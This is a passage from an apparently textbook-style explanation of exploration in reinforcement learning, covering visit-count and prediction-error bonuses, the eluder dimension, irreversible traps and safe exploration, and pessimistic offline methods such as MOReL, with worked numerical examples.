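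The designer also has to know the form of the optimal values, which is often harder than knowing the form of the transitions. Suppose a robot moves along a line by fixed distances and gets more reward the closer it is to a goal at position 0. Its transitions are linear in its position, but its optimal values peak at 0 and fall off on both sides, so no linear function of position can represent them. If the designer moves the goal, an agent that learns values directly must learn them all again, whereas KWIK-Rmax can keep its transition learner and needs only a new reward function.

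## Exploring when there are too many states to count

An agent that plays a video game from the screen faces a large number of states with no known structure to exploit. Even if it shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 pixels and makes every pixel either black or white, the number of possible frames has more than 500 digits. R-max would treat nearly every state-action pair as unknown and give them all the same value, 1/(1 − γ), so the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

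Practical methods replace the labels "known" and "unknown" with a number that falls gradually as a situation becomes more familiar. The agent adds this number to its reward as an exploration bonus and otherwise learns as usual.

### Bonuses that shrink with visits

The β/√n bonus in MBIE, described earlier, has this form. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the visit count, because the error of an average does too. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus of at most β/n, with β fixed in advance, cannot make an algorithm PAC-MDP.

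The reason is that such a bonus can shrink faster than the estimation error it has to offset. Suppose action A always gives 0.5, while action B gives 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 0. The agent has tried A so often that its bonus is negligible, and it has tried B 100 times. With β = 1, a bonus of β/√n adds 0.1 to B's estimate, so B looks worse than A only if its average is below 0.4, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. A bonus of β/n adds only 0.01, and the chance that B looks worse is about one in ten. If B does look worse, the agent stops trying it and never corrects the estimate.

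*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) compares bonuses with R-max on small benchmarks. In one, the agent chooses among six slot machines, with chances of winning from 1 to 0.01 and rewards from 50 to 6,000. Over 5,000 steps, MBIE with a bonus collected an average of 9.5 million in reward and R-max 2.8 million, across 1,000 runs and each with its best settings. R-max ignores its data on an action until it has tried the action m times, which uses up many steps when a machine pays out once in a hundred tries. On a second task, where the agent swims up a river against the current, the difference was only about 3 per cent.

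One test used a 50-by-50 maze with the largest reward in one corner and smaller rewards in two others. Epsilon-greedy with 20 per cent random moves did not learn a policy within 5 per cent of the best in any of 20 runs. An agent with a visit-based bonus did so in all 20, but came within 0.2 per cent in only 10. The bonus can distort the final policy if it is still large when the agent should have stopped exploring. Szita and Lőrincz therefore keep two value functions, one for real rewards and one for bonuses, and add them when choosing an action. The designer can then switch off exploration immediately by ignoring the bonus function.

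### Estimating counts for images

All these bonuses require states that repeat. To extend them to images, Bellemare and colleagues use a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images seen so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to an image before training on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were keeping counts, ρ would be N/n, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

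N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because one more example barely changes the model's estimate.

Bellemare and colleagues first tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then rose roughly in line with the true count, although the cars were in different places each time. But it was only a fraction of the true count, and it also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because frames of the chicken waiting look partly like frames of it reaching the far side.

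They then added a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) to the reward in five Atari games where epsilon-greedy explores poorly, with five runs per game. The largest gains were in *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Part of the advantage over earlier agents may come from the new agent also learning from the total rewards of whole episodes. Later agents have scored higher, but these results showed that a visit bonus could work without repeated states.

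Pseudo-counts become inaccurate if the density model learns at the wrong speed. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple density model with a neural network, notes that the theory needs a learning rate that falls over time. If a model instead always moves each probability 0.1 per cent of the way towards the latest observation, the pseudo-count for an image that makes up 1 per cent of all frames settles at about 10. After a million frames the true count is 10,000, so the bonus is about 30 times too large, and it does not shrink with further visits.

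The bonus also depends only on the image, so an action the agent has never tried in a familiar room gets no extra bonus, even if its outcome is entirely unknown. A density model may also treat two frames as nearly the same when they differ in one small but important detail, such as whether the player is carrying a key. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) describes a simpler method that converts each state to a short code and counts how often each code occurs. This method has a similar weakness, because all states with the same code share one count.

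### Rewarding prediction errors

Another family of methods needs no counts. The agent trains a network to predict what happens next and uses the squared prediction error as the bonus. The bonus is high where the network has little experience, but it also stays high where the outcome is random. If the agent can toss a coin, even a perfect model predicts heads with probability 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 every time. The usual example is a television showing random static, which the agent may watch indefinitely.

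One remedy is to reward learning progress, the drop in prediction error after each new observation. The coin then no longer attracts the agent, but the bonus can vanish too fast. The table shows the average bonus for tossing a fair coin when the agent predicts the observed frequency of heads.

| Bonus | After 100 tosses | After 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
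| Learning progress | 0.000025 | 0.0000000025 |

Bellemare and colleagues prove that information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, is never larger than one over the pseudo-count. Together with Kolter and Ng's proof, this bound implies that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain explores too little for a PAC-MDP guarantee, even in small environments.

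Random network distillation (2018) changes what the network has to predict. The designer gives one network random weights and never trains it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared difference between their outputs. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the first network's output is always the same for a given state, so the second network can in principle learn to predict it exactly.

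For example, suppose both networks are linear, with two input features. The random network has weights [0.7, −0.4], and the second network starts at [0, 0]. After enough visits to the state [1, 0], the second network has weights [0.7, 0]. Its squared error is 0 at [1, 0] and 0.16 at [0, 1], which the agent has never visited. But if the random network's second weight had been 0.01, the error at [0, 1] would be 0.0001, and the agent would take an unvisited state for a familiar one. Using many random outputs makes this mistake unlikely with linear networks. This may not hold for deep networks, because the second network may generalise to states whose outcomes the agent can't predict.

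The error also measures how familiar the state is, not how well the agent knows what its actions do there. It can reach zero after a few visits, long before the agent has seen enough outcomes to estimate their probabilities. A television that shows a different random picture every time can still keep the agent watching, since each picture is a new input.

### The eluder dimension

Unlike these bonuses, a KWIK bound limits how often a new situation can surprise the agent, but in 2008 Li and colleagues left open what "dimension" of a hypothesis class determines the bound. Russo and Van Roy introduced a closely related measure, the eluder dimension, in 2013 to analyse optimistic exploration, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) applied it to model-based learning.

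The eluder dimension of a function class at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which every input is new. An input is new if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on it, even though their squared differences on the earlier inputs add up to at most ε².

*A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) describes a version in which one of the two functions is always the true one. Each input in the sequence must then have an alternative function that fits all the earlier inputs but is wrong on this one. If observations are exact and the alternative has to fit perfectly, this version nearly answers the question from 2008:

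- Suppose the alternative is wrong by more than 2ε. The learner can't tell it from the true function, and no prediction is within ε of both, so the learner has to return "I don't know" for every input in the sequence.
- Now take a learner that keeps every function consistent with its data. If their outputs for a new input span at most 2ε, it predicts the midpoint, which is within ε of the truth. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", and at least one remaining function is wrong by more than ε.

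In the worst case over true functions, the best possible KWIK bound therefore lies between the lengths of the longest sequences for 2ε and for ε. This agrees with the earlier examples, where the bound was d for linear functions of d features and 3 for the distance to a hidden point in the plane. For the machine with n switches, each of the 2^(n/2) settings in the sequence is a new input.

When outcomes are noisy, the number of steps on which plausible functions still differ by more than ε is at most proportional to the eluder dimension times ln|F|/ε², where |F| is the number of functions in the class. For linear functions, the eluder dimension is proportional to the number of features, d, up to a logarithm. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives an explicit bound on this dimension, which is about 340 for 10 features, ε = 0.1, and weights and features of length at most 1. The logarithm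 of the number of weight vectors the learner must distinguish also grows in proportion to d, so the total number of steps grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. This is better than the d³/ε⁴ of the older KWIK regression. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, it is ten thousand instead of ten million, before constants. The d²/ε² bound requires bounded inputs and a known noise level, but the agent may choose its inputs based on earlier outcomes.

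The bounds are much worse for neural networks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold. Such a neuron can be active only for inputs in one narrow range of directions. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many such ranges, and finding the neuron inactive in one gives no information about the others. This analysis therefore gives no useful bound for optimistic exploration with an unrestricted network. A high eluder dimension does not show that learning is impossible, however, because a different algorithm can do better for single ReLU neurons.

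### When no function in the class is right

A small eluder dimension helps little if the class doesn't contain the true function, a case Li and colleagues listed as another open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the definition so that the best available function may have some approximation error. They prove that an efficient learner in this weaker sense still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent is no longer guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, though, because more data won't remove the approximation error, and planning over many steps can magnify it. Learning can also be substantially slower, even for simple problems, partly because the learner can't rule out a function over a small mismatch that the best one in the class may share.

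### Exploration in large models

Reinforcement learning for large language models usually explores by random sampling instead of giving a bonus for unknown actions. The model generates several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Some methods add a reward for keeping the choices varied. Like epsilon-greedy, this approach doesn't track what the model has yet to try.

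It works better than on the chain described earlier because training on text has already made the model likely to take sensible steps. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each right with probability 0.9, about 12 per cent of its attempts succeed. If the probability is 0.5, fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, and sampling 64 answers per problem would almost never produce a success to learn from.

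Counting texts is no easier than counting images, since almost every long answer is new. A designer can instead compute a bonus by applying the KWIK regression's uncertainty measure to the features in the network's last layer. An answer then earns a high bonus if its features point in a direction where the agent has little data. But the guarantee for linear regression holds only if the features stay fixed and the target is close to linear in them. Training the whole network changes the features, so old measurements of uncertainty may no longer apply.

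Another option is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random from those still plausible given its data and acts for a whole episode as if it were correct. Russel's survey reports that this often does much better than optimistic methods, which must allow for the worst case in every state-action pair at once. The usual guarantee for posterior sampling holds on average over environments drawn from the agent's prior beliefs. With a large network, the agent can only approximate the random draw, for instance by training several networks and picking one.

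Theorists are still extending these guarantees. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses a variant of the eluder dimension to bound the uncertainty an agent accumulates. Such a proof applies to a large network only if the network's function class has a small enough dimension and contains a good approximation to the truth, and if the computed bonus covers the model's actual error. No general result establishes all three conditions for the networks in current use. A designer can at least test the bonus on situations kept out of training, by checking whether the model's errors are larger where the bonus is higher. If errors are just as large where the bonus is low, a low bonus does not show that the agent knows what will happen, though the bonus may still help it explore.

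## Checking whether a mistake can be undone

R-max, KWIK-Rmax and the bonus methods all send the agent towards things it cannot yet predict. Before using any of them, a designer should check whether the agent could get back to its starting state from every state it might reach. If it could, a bad outcome wastes some time, but otherwise a single exploratory action may lose the agent all later reward.

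In a finite environment, this check requires a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The designer searches forwards from the start to find every state the agent could reach, then backwards to find every state with a path to the start. If a state is in the first group but not the second, the agent can reach it but can't return to the start. If there are no such states, the agent can always get back eventually. Researchers call an environment ergodic or communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other.

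A path back may still be too long to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that come after a 50-step return count for only 0.5 per cent of their value. The check also covers only what the state includes. If the state includes a robot's position but not whether a vase is broken, a robot that breaks the vase can return to its starting state without repairing it.

### Why the theorem allows the trap

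The two-door example fails this check because the agent can't come back through either door. Like R-max, KWIK-Rmax values an untried door at 10, slightly more than waiting, so it opens one anyway. If it picks at random, it earns 4.5 on average, while staying earns 5.

The optimistic model doesn't include the chance that a door leads to the good room, so the odds make no difference to this choice. If only one of 100 doors led there, each untried door would still have a value of 10 in the model, although opening one at random would be worth 0.09 on average. Opening a door is better than staying only if the chance of finding the good room is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

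None of this contradicts the KWIK-Rmax theorem, because sample complexity compares the agent only with the best it can do from its current state. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by opening the right door.

| Step | Where the agent is | Best possible value from there | Value of the agent's strategy | Counts as a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 and all later steps | Behind the right door | 0 | 0 | No |

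The trapped agent has lost everything it could have earned, but it has made only one counted mistake. An agent that stays at the start forever makes a mistake on every step, because its value of 5 is less than 9 − ε for any ε below 4. The trapped agent therefore scores far better on sample complexity than the cautious one.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the same problem with an example in which one action leads to "Heaven" and another to "Hell". They point out that criteria of this kind count an agent in Hell as successful.

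### What E3 and R-max assume about return

Kearns and Singh first prove their average-reward result for environments in which each policy has the same long-run average reward from every starting state. Early mistakes then have no lasting effect, so an agent that earns 0 for a thousand steps and 1 for the next million still averages 0.999. But in the two-door environment, a policy's average can depend on which room the agent is in.

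For such environments, Kearns and Singh lower the target. They score each policy by its lowest average reward over all starting states, and E3 only has to match the highest of these scores. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the target for R-max the same way from the outset. In the two-door example, the best policy averages 1 from the start and 0 from behind the right door, so the target is 0, and an agent trapped behind that door meets it.

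Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice with a similar example, in which every action but one leads to a state of very low value. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which action is good without trying them, so no algorithm can guarantee finding it safely. This justifies a weaker theorem, but it doesn't make the algorithm safe to use where such states exist.

The mixing time in these theorems doesn't reveal traps either. The policy that opens the left door earns 0 once and 1 from then on, so its average is within 0.1 of its long-run level after ten steps, which is a short mixing time even though both doors are irreversible. The diameter is more informative because it is infinite if some state can't be reached from another, and a regret bound that depends on it then guarantees nothing. Strehl and colleagues consider it an advantage that sample complexity bounds don't depend on mixing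 time or diameter, but this also means the bounds are the same whether or not the environment contains traps.

### Agents that have to try everything

More sophisticated exploration would not remove the danger if the agent must eventually become optimal in every environment in a very broad class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments can have infinitely many states, and their rules can change over time.

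Their theorem covers strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment of the class, the gap between such an agent's value and the best possible value from its current situation must shrink to zero with probability 1. This requirement forces the agent to keep trying everything, although even a trapped agent satisfies it, because its value is compared only with the best it can still achieve.

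One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. Suppose an agent has made n such jumps without success and never jumps again, although it keeps having the opportunity. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The class contains an environment that matches the real one so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after jump n + 1.
2. Nothing the agent has observed rules this environment out.
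3. If the agent is in that environment and never jumps again, its value stays well below the best possible.
4. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must therefore jump again. The same reasoning applies after every later jump, so it must jump infinitely often.

If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is about 0.7 per cent, and that chance falls towards zero as the jumps continue.

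Step 3 depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent can't keep getting close to the maximum reward forever in the real environment. An agent that could do so would have no reason to try anything else. But they note that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

Under the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, after some point, no plan gives the agent a recognisable chance of causing the event. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that is unable to destroy itself "incapacitated". They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

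Incapacitation isn't necessarily bad when the event is a specific accident. If someone fences off the roof, jumping off it becomes inaccessible, and the theorem is satisfied without harm to the agent. Cohen and colleagues' argument is stronger for destruction in general, because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself would have lost much of its ability to act. The theorem also sets no deadline, so it doesn't show that an agent will do something dangerous within its working life.

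One response is to give up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with probabilities for the possible environments and explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. In Cohen and colleagues' example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 has a 50 per cent chance of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to between 0 and 1, trying action 1 once at the start and then acting on the result has a value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

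If action 1 still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. If action 1 starts to give rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given the alternative. They also propose an agent, described in a later section, that leaves exploration to a mentor.

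Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, has prior knowledge of the dangers, or has outside help. E3 and R-max rely on recovery, and the methods below rely on prior knowledge.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

An unknown state-action pair may give a high reward, but it may also lead to a trap. In safe exploration, the agent is optimistic about the reward and pessimistic about the danger, so it looks for unknown pairs that could be valuable but tries one only if it has good evidence that it can get back.

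Checking in advance whether a mistake can be undone requires a learner that generalises. An agent that counts visits to each state-action pair separately can learn where an action leads only by taking it, so under a pessimistic safety rule it would never take a new action. A robot that shares data across a terrain type can test its movements on gravel near its base, then predict their effects on gravel at the edge of a slope. With a KWIK learner, the robot can also tell which movements it still has to test near the base.

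Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn the ability to return into a constraint on the agent's plan. They imagine someone recalling the agent at a random time T. The plan is safe if there is a return policy for which

probability of getting home from the state at time T ≥ required safety level.

This probability is an average over the possible recall times, the random outcomes and the agent's beliefs about the environment. Among the plans that satisfy the constraint, the agent picks the one with the highest total of rewards and exploration bonuses.

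The constraint requires a single return policy for all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the agent can't tell which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing it.

Averaging the possible environments into one model would also be unsafe. Suppose a gate is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens it with probability 0.5, so the gate would open within ten pushes 99.9 per cent of the time. In reality, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being shut in, however often it pushes.

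Even deciding whether any plan meets the constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter constraint that the agent can handle in two planning steps. It first computes a cautious estimate of its chance of getting home from each state, then finds the best exploration plan that keeps this estimate high enough. In one of their small grid worlds, the method treated a 20 per cent chance of being stranded as 40 per cent.

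In a test, a simulated rover used the method to explore a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much exploration reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
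|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned more than twice as much under even the strictest constraint. A constraint of 0.98 applied to the average model did as badly as no constraint. These figures come from a single area, and the best safety level depends on how much the designer would mind losing the rover.

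The safety level applies to each plan separately rather than to exploration as a whole, because in Moldovan and Abbeel's pseudocode the agent's current state becomes "home" each time it replans. If the agent had to take 50 separate risks, each with a 98 per cent chance of return, its chance of getting through them all would be about 36 per cent.

In the two-door example, a strict return constraint keeps the agent at the start, where it earns 5. The agent would have to stay there even if it knew the left room was good, because the constraint rules out all one-way moves. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework also allows the constraint to be a minimum expected total reward, which would let the agent go through a door it knew led to a good room.

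### Growing a safe set

Another approach starts with a few states the designer knows are safe and adds others as evidence accumulates. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at unvisited states from measurements nearby and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The agent adds a state only if the state is safe even at the unfavourable end of this margin and the agent can get there and back through safe states.

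Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees. The model predicts 15 degrees for the next square, give or take 6, so the slope should be at most 21 degrees and the square qualifies. For the square beyond, it predicts 15 degrees, give or take 12, so the slope could be 27 degrees and the rover stays out. After the rover takes measurements on the first square, the margin for the second might fall to 7 degrees, and that square would qualify too.

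In a simulation on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, this method explored over 80 per cent of the ground the rover could safely reach, and stayed out of a crater. A version that ignored the need to return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for return was no safer, because every state was reachable in its model of the rover's movements.

This method assumes the agent already knows where each movement leads and only has to learn which places are safe. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) extends the approach to unknown, random transitions. The agent uses what it has learned about one state-action pair to predict the outcomes of similar ones. It adds new pairs to the safe set only if it can reach them and return without leaving the enlarged set. This gives a PAC-MDP guarantee together with safety during learning, but the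 agent may never reach a better region if the only way there passes through states it can't show to be safe.

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 work asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and doesn't need an initial safe set. It can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor even when some mistakes are irreversible, but it needs a measure of which situations are similar. Each method therefore depends on information that the agent can't safely learn by itself.

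| Method | What the designer must supply | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R-max and KWIK-Rmax | Assurance that the agent can return from every state | One try leads into a trap |
| Return constraint | Initial beliefs about the environment, a home state and a safety level | The agent overestimates its chance of getting home |
| Safe set with a Gaussian process | A safe starting set, the effects of movements, a safety limit and how smoothly safety varies | A sudden drop between two measured points looks safe |
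| Safe set with analogies | A safe starting set and which state-action pairs are similar | Experience with a safe action makes a dangerous one look safe |
| Asking a mentor | A mentor and a measure of similarity between states | The agent doesn't ask because a dangerous state looks familiar |

A designer can test for these errors in a simulator by adding traps that break the assumption, such as a crevasse narrower than the distance between measurements, and counting how often the agent falls into one.

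## Treating unknown transitions as bad when the data are fixed

An agent that can't safely gather its own experience can sometimes learn from data on what others did, such as hospital treatment records or logs of human driving. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset like this, without interacting with the environment during training. It takes no risks while it learns, but it also gets none of the feedback that R-max and KWIK-Rmax use to correct their optimism.

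### Why optimism fails without new data

As He (2023) notes in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an offline agent can't correct its model by exploring. If an offline learner gave every unknown state-action pair the highest possible value, its final policy would seek out pairs that the dataset doesn't cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a policy that confidently chooses poorly supported actions and fails when deployed.

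Using the model's best guess for unknown pairs isn't safe either, because planning favors plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all really worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 such plans it will be about 8.9, so comparing more plans increases the overestimate. Errors also tend to be larger for plans that include unknown pairs, so these plans turn up more often among the highest estimates.

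Researchers call this model exploitation. An online agent would run the plan, earn 5 instead of the predicted 7.5, and learn from the difference. An offline agent can't test its plan this way, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Ross and Bagnell showed this in 2012 for the simple method of fitting a model to fixed data and planning with it.

### MOReL step by step

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, reverse the assumption about unknown pairs. Their algorithm, whose name stands for model-based offline reinforcement learning, takes the reward function as given and learns only the transitions. Rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax. It works as follows:

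1. Learn a transition model from the dataset.
2. Build a detector that marks a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model misplaces at most a share α of the next-state probability. Mark all other pairs as unknown.
3. Build a pessimistic model. Known pairs keep their predicted transitions. Every unknown pair leads with certainty to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step.
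4. Compute a near-optimal policy for the pessimistic model. The planner can start from a policy that imitates the one used to collect the data.
5. Return that policy.

Under step 2, a pair can count as unknown even if the model is right about it, because a pair counts as known only if we can tell that the model is right. A KWIK learner trained on the dataset would meet this requirement with high probability.

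The two algorithms match almost line by line:

| Stage | KWIK-Rmax | MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | The agent's own actions | A fixed dataset |
| Test for a known pair | Both learners return a prediction | The detector guarantees an error of at most α |
| Where an unknown pair leads in the model | Back to the same state | To HALT |
| Reward there at every step | 1, the highest possible | −κ |
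| Plan | Near-optimal in the optimistic model | Near-optimal in the pessimistic model |
| After planning | Act, update the learners, plan again | Stop |
| If the assumption about a pair is wrong | The agent tries the pair and finds out | The agent avoids the pair and never finds out |

Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that E3 and R-max had already divided the environment into known and unknown parts, but say that neither used this division to encourage pessimism. This is clearly true of R-max, but E3 comes closer than they suggest. If rewards are never negative, E3's exploitation plan is already the best plan in a pessimistic model, because the extra state s₀ gives no reward. The difference is that E3 can explore when that plan is poor, while MOReL has to use it anyway.

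### Why the real value is unlikely to disappoint

Write V(π) for the value of a policy π in the real environment, averaged over starting states, and Vp(π) for its value in the pessimistic model. Let d be the distance between the true and the estimated distributions of starting states. Let T be the number of steps before π first takes an unknown pair in the real environment, with T infinite if it never does. Theorem 1 sets κ = Rmax and bounds Vp(π) on both sides, for every policy:

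Vp(π) ≤ V(π) + e

Vp(π) ≥ V(π) − e − E[γ^T] × 2Rmax/(1 − γ)

where e = 2Rmax·d/(1 − γ) + 2γRmax·α/(1 − γ)².

The error e comes from mistakes about where runs start and about the transitions of known pairs. The last term is the loss from treating unknown pairs as bad, and it is large if the policy soon reaches one.

To see why this holds, suppose that the model has the right starting states and is exact on known pairs. A run in the pessimistic model matches a run in the real environment until the policy reaches an unknown pair. From the next step on, every reward in the pessimistic model is −Rmax, and rewards in the real environment can't be lower, so the pessimistic value is never above the real one. It can be lower by at most 2Rmax per later step, or 2Rmax/(1 − γ) in total, and discounting this by γ^T gives the last term.

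If the model also misplaces up to α of the probability at each step, the errors build up over the run as in the simulation lemma, which gives the term with α. The term with d covers runs in which the model starts in the wrong state.

With Rmax = 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.001 and d = 0.01, e is 0.38, so a policy with a pessimistic value of 6 has a true value of at least 5.62, even if it sometimes leaves the data. But by Hoeffding's inequality, an α of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million observations of a single pair with two possible outcomes, at a failure probability of 5 per cent.

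Corollary 2 turns the theorem into a limit on how much the agent loses. Suppose the planner's policy is within ε_π of the best in the pessimistic model. Its pessimistic value is then at least that of the truly optimal policy π* minus ε_π. Applying the lower bound to π* and the upper bound to the planner's policy gives

V(π*) − V(planner's policy) ≤ ε_π + 2e + E[γ^T*] × 2Rmax/(1 − γ),

where T* is T for the optimal policy. More computation reduces ε_π and more data of the same kind reduce e, but the last term remains if the data never include something the optimal policy does.

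How much remains depends on how soon the optimal policy would meet an unknown pair. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 20, the whole range of possible values, if this happens at once. It is about 7 if this happens after ten steps, 2.4 after twenty and 0.1 after fifty. The R-max proof contains a very similar expectation, E[γ^τ], but there a large value meant the agent was likely to reach an unknown pair and learn from it.

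The corollary doesn't require data on bad policies. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimism means the data need to cover only a single policy instead of all policies, and the agent can then compete with any policy that the data cover well. A planner without pessimism also needs accurate estimates for the policies it should reject, since it might otherwise overrate one of them.

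With enough runs, every pair that the data-collecting policy takes becomes known, so the last term vanishes when we substitute that policy for π*. The policy MOReL returns is then at most ε_π + 2e worse than the one that collected the data. Kidambi and colleagues prove this for a number of runs that grows with the inverse square of the rarest pair's share of visits. If that share is 1 per cent, this is on the order of 10,000 runs, before constants and logarithms.

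In the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid the loss from missing data. The proof uses a chain of states with three actions in each and a reward only at the far end, where most runs start. The rest start at the near end, and the data show almost nothing about the states between. With γ = 0.99, the chain has about 47 states. The best policy crosses it in 46 steps, but a policy learned from the data has to guess the way, which takes at least 10,000 steps on average. By then, discounting has reduced the reward's value to close to zero. This gives a lower bound on the loss that matches MOReL's upper bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

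### The two doors with a fixed dataset

In the two-door example, suppose the dataset contains many steps of staying at the start and nothing else. Both doors are then unknown. By the formula for the pessimistic model with κ = 1, opening a door earns its usual reward of 0 at that step and −1 at every later step:

0 + 0.9 × (−1)/(1 − 0.9) = −9.

(Kidambi and colleagues' accompanying text gives the unknown pair itself a reward of −κ too, which would make the door worth −10. The agent's choice is the same.)

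Staying is worth 5, so the agent stays forever. It avoids the trap behind the right door but never learns that 9 was available behind the left one. R-max valued each door at 10 on the same evidence and opened one. The size of κ hardly matters here, since even with κ = 0 a door would be worth 0, which is less than staying.

What the agent does changes only if the data show the whole way to the better outcome:

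| Dataset, besides staying | Left door in the model | Right door in the model | Agent's choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9 | −9 | Stay | 5 |
| Right door and the room behind it | −9 | 0 | Stay | 5 |
| Left door, but no steps in the room | −7.2 | −9 | Stay | 5 |
| Left door and the room behind it | 9 | −9 | Open the left door | 9 |

In the third row, the agent knows that the left door leads to the left room, but not what any action does there. It therefore expects a single reward of 1 in the room and then HALT. This is worth 1 − 9 = −8 from the room, or −7.2 from the start, so a record that ends at the door helps it little more than no record.

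In the last row, the agent does as well as possible without any data on the right door. A planner that relied on the model's guesses might generalise from the left door, predict that the right door also leads to a reward of 1 per step, and so rate the trap as highly as the good room.

Whoever produced that record had to open the left door without knowing what was behind it. In offline learning, the person or system that collects the data does the exploring and faces its dangers. This can be an improvement if the collector is a human expert who knows which risks are acceptable.

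### Detecting unfamiliar pairs in practice

The theorem assumes a detector that can guarantee the model's accuracy, and nobody knows how to build one for general neural networks. Kidambi and colleagues instead train four networks to predict the next state, using the same data in different orders and different initial weights. Their detector marks a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of the predictions is above a threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies measuring disagreement on the grounds that it reflects a lack of data rather than randomness in the environment. For example, networks trained on enough tosses of a coin should all predict the same average.

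They set the threshold from the dataset, as the mean disagreement plus β standard deviations. For example, if disagreement over the dataset has a mean of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.25, they would try β = 0, 5 and 10, which give thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The lowest threshold marks every pair with above-average disagreement as unknown, including those in the dataset. The highest marks no pair in the dataset as unknown. When disagreement in an imagined run crosses the threshold, the program ends the run and applies a large penalty, in place of HALT.

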